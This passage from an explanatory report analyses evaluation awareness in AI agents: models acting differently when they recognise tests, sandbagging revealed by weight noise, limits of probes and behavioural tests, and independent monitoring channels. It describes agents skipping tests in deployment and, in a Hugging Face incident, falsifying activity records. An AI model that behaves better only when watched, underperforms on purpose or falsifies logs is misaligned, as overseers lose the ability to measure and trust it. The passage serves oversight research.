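| Unspoken awareness weakens, or something else changes internally | 39–47% |
| The neurons' direct contribution to refusal disappears | 48–57% |

The share for the first route is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The share for the second is an upper limit for unspoken awareness, since it includes any other internal change the researchers couldn't identify. About half of the effect therefore didn't pass through awareness. These shares come from one model and one benchmark, and they depend on the assumption that a single direction in the activations captures most of the refusal mechanism.

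An overseer who suppresses an agent's awareness of being assessed, but ignores any direct effect of the intervention on behavior, could overcorrect badly. Suppose that suppressing awareness raised the release agent's measured rate of skipped tests from 5.6% to 26%. If only half of that rise came through awareness, the corrected rate would be about 16% rather than 26%.

Feng and colleagues also compared three stages in the training of the OLMo 3 model. Stated awareness was similar after the first two stages but much higher after the third, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They suggest, but did not test, that awareness may be a by-product of models learning to anticipate what evaluators reward. If so, awareness will be hard to avoid, because this kind of training also improves models' reasoning.

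### What passing or failing a test can prove

Evaluation awareness makes it harder for an overseer to learn how a model tends to behave. An overseer who wants to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability faces a related problem. Some have observed that tests can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. The usual reason given is that a better prompt might have brought the ability out. Mahran argues in an October 2026 preprint that the evaluator also limits what tests can show.

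Two inputs belong to the same group for a model if the model can't tell them apart. These groups make up the model's partition, and an evaluator has a partition too. A model's or an evaluator's conclusion about an input can depend only on which group the input is in.

Mahran illustrates this with 20 worked solutions. Each has a final answer from 0 to 9, and its reasoning is either valid or flawed. The evaluator reads only the final answer, so it can't distinguish between the two solutions that share each answer. The task is to send back a solution that the evaluator can't distinguish from the one it sent.

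- One model misreads 8 as 3. It gives the same reply to both, so if the evaluator tries both, it will see at least one failure.
- Another model reads only the final answers. It replies with a valid solution that has the right answer, and always passes.
- A third model reads the reasoning as well, but can give exactly the same replies as the second.

The evaluator can therefore certify that the last two models tell the ten answers apart, but it can't certify that either is unable to judge reasoning, because their replies are identical. Mahran calls this kind of test the echo test and proves that no other test the evaluator can grade would reveal more about which distinctions a model draws.

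This kind of test is also a poor way to detect concealment. If the overseer treated failure as a sign of concealment, it would suspect the first model because of an honest mistake, but it would not suspect the third, even if that model were hiding its ability to judge reasoning.

Asking the models doesn't help, because the model that misreads 8 as 3 has the same percept for both digits and will give the same report about each. Even with honest introspection, it can't discover the blind spot unless it sees the two inputs side by side or someone who can tell them apart points out the mistake. If a model might be dishonest, testing can expose a false claim that it can tell two inputs apart, but not a false claim that it can't.

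The same limit applies to probes that read a network's activations. A probe typically compresses thousands of numbers into a single score, so many different internal states get the same score. If two inputs get different scores, the network represents them differently, but if they get the same score, either the network doesn't separate them or the probe has discarded the difference. Only a probe that discards no information could prove that a distinction is absent from the activations it reads.

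A probe can easily miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. The six open-weight models distinguished evaluation from deployment at some layers, so a probe of another layer might have found nothing. Feng and colleagues' probe for unspoken awareness had an AUROC of 0.81 on held-out examples. That is accurate enough to show that an intervention had some effect, but a model with a low score might still be aware of the test.

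### How far the argument reaches

The theorems follow from their assumptions, but a language-model agent violates several of these.

**Determinism.** The theory requires the model to always give the same reply to the same input and carry nothing over from one test to the next. Language models usually choose their words partly at random. Mahran handles this by counting the random numbers as part of the input, but an evaluator often can't control them. A model that can't tell two inputs apart might then pass on both by luck, with probability at most one in four. If the evaluator tries each input five times, the chance of passing every time falls to at most about one in 1,000, so randomness is manageable. Memory is a harder problem because many agents keep notes between tasks, and the theory doesn't cover such agents.

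The evaluator is sure to find a blind spot only if it tries both of the inputs that the model confuses. It can easily try them all when there are 20 solutions, but if there are a million possible inputs and it tries 10,000 at random, it has about a one in 10,000 chance of trying both inputs in a particular pair.

In the theory, a model either always tells two inputs apart or never does. Real models can confuse two inputs only some of the time, and Mahran leaves open how well the results carry over to them.

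A model that can repeat any prompt word for word counts as telling all prompts apart, even if it understands none of them. Most language models can do this with short prompts, so they pass the echo test trivially. Their wrong answers show a lack of competence, which the theory doesn't measure. The lower bound that the test certifies is therefore nearly useless for these models.

The most alarming result is that no behavioural test, however skilled the evaluator, can distinguish a weak model from a stronger one that imitates it exactly. But the proof shows only that a suitable set of replies exists. To produce them, the stronger model would have to work out how the weaker one would answer every question, including its mistakes, and Mahran doesn't claim that any model can do this. In the monitor experiment, the monitor still caught most attempts by models that knew about it.

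A model that imitates a weaker one imperfectly leaves evidence, but it is hard to interpret. An unusual pattern of mistakes shows that the model differs from a particular weaker model. To conclude that it is also hiding something, the overseer needs some idea of how honest models of that strength behave.

The argument also concerns proof, while most overseers work with probabilities. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. A model with the ability has a 10% chance of hiding it perfectly, and otherwise the test will reveal it 95% of the time. If the test finds nothing, the probability that the model has the ability falls from 50% to 13%, so the test was worth running. However, better prompts and more attempts can never bring that probability below 9%, because they don't affect the chance of perfect hiding.

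Mahran concludes that a safety case based only on behaviour must assume the model's cooperation. It seems most useful to read this to mean that the assumption may be reasonable for a particular model, but needs separate evidence, which more behavioural testing can't provide.

### Making tests harder to recognise

The simplest remedy for evaluation awareness is a more realistic test. If the agent in the earlier example recognised only half of the evaluations, the measured rate would rise from 5.6% to 11%. If it recognised only 10% of them, the measured rate would equal the deployed rate of 18.2%. So the agent can recognise a test some of the time, as long as it takes the test for a test no more often than it takes real work for one.

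Current benchmarks seem far from this standard. On a subset of the benchmarks that Li and colleagues examined, three leading models identified the transcripts as evaluations in over 83% of their answers on average. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI proposed building tests from real conversations by removing the last reply and having the model under test write a new one. This keeps the user's natural phrasing, but the earlier replies may come from another model. In Li and colleagues' experiment, traces of the other model survived even when the judge rewrote several messages, so the conversations should preferably come from the same model family as the model under test.

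A test can also lose its realism if developers publish it and later models learn what it looks like. A hidden test is a post-policy intervention only while the model's policy takes no account of it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites 2026 work by Deckenbach and colleagues suggesting that knowledge of evaluations, picked up in training, may make models behave more safely even when they never mention a test.

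An overseer can also make real tasks harder to tell from tests. If the company inspects real releases at random and tells the agent so, the agent may mistake more of them for evaluations. If it mistook 80% of them for evaluations, its deployed rate would fall to the measured 5.6%. Random inspection improves the agent's behaviour as well as the measurement, but only while the agent can't tell which releases the company will inspect.

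### Changing the model during the test

Internal interventions don't require a realistic test. The overseer can suppress the neurons associated with the model's awareness of being tested, rerun the evaluation and see whether behaviour gets worse. Feng and colleagues' results suggest preserving the parts of the network that directly support safe behaviour, and suppressing random neurons as a control. Even then, an unchanged score could mean that the model doesn't act on its awareness, or that the intervention didn't remove all of it.

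A different kind of intervention adds random noise to a model's weights. Mahran describes experiments by Tice and colleagues, published in 2025, on models that underperformed on purpose. Noise normally makes a model worse, but some of these models improved, probably because the noise disrupted the underperformance before it damaged their abilities. When models were instructed to underperform, adding noise raised scores significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. There is less evidence for models that had only an incentive to underperform, since it comes from a single model.

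The theorem about exact imitation doesn't rule this out, because it concerns tests of an unchanged model. An improvement under noise is good evidence of a hidden ability, but a decline isn't good evidence that there is none, because the noise may have destroyed the hidden ability too. Tice and colleagues warn that the improvement may be weaker on harder tasks, and dangerous abilities are likely to involve hard tasks.

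### Comparing independent channels

The last remedy is to observe the agent through several channels, such as its own account, its activations and the logs of other machines. An extra monitor helps only if it can distinguish situations that the existing monitors can't. In Mahran's model, asking the same judge again adds nothing, and a second judge with similar blind spots adds little. Asking the agent to explain itself doesn't add an independent channel if the explanation comes through the same text the agent already controls.

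Mahran shows that an agent that controls one channel can make its overseer mistake one situation for another only if every other channel looks the same in both. Suppose the release agent writes its own report, while a build server that it can't alter records whether the tests ran but not which ones. The overseer could use the server's record to catch a false report about whether any tests ran, but not one about which tests ran, so the company should have the server record that as well.

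The limit holds only if the overseer compares the agent's reports with the other channels and the agent can't influence those channels. The first condition fails if a company stores the server's records but never checks them against the reports. The second failed in the Hugging Face incident, where some agents had found ways to falsify an activity record, so a channel that seemed independent was not. Activations aren't necessarily independent either, since training against a probe can change what the probe detects.

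With a reliable server log, the company can directly measure how often the agent skips tests in deployment. If the agent skipped tests on 5.6% of tasks in an evaluation, the company should expect about 6 skipped tests in 100 real tasks. If the agent's true rate is 18.2%, there would be about 18, far too many to attribute to chance. The company can make this check without a theory of what the agent recognises or believes, but it has to let the agent do real work first. That is acceptable for skipped tests but not for behaviour that could cause a disaster the first time it occurs.
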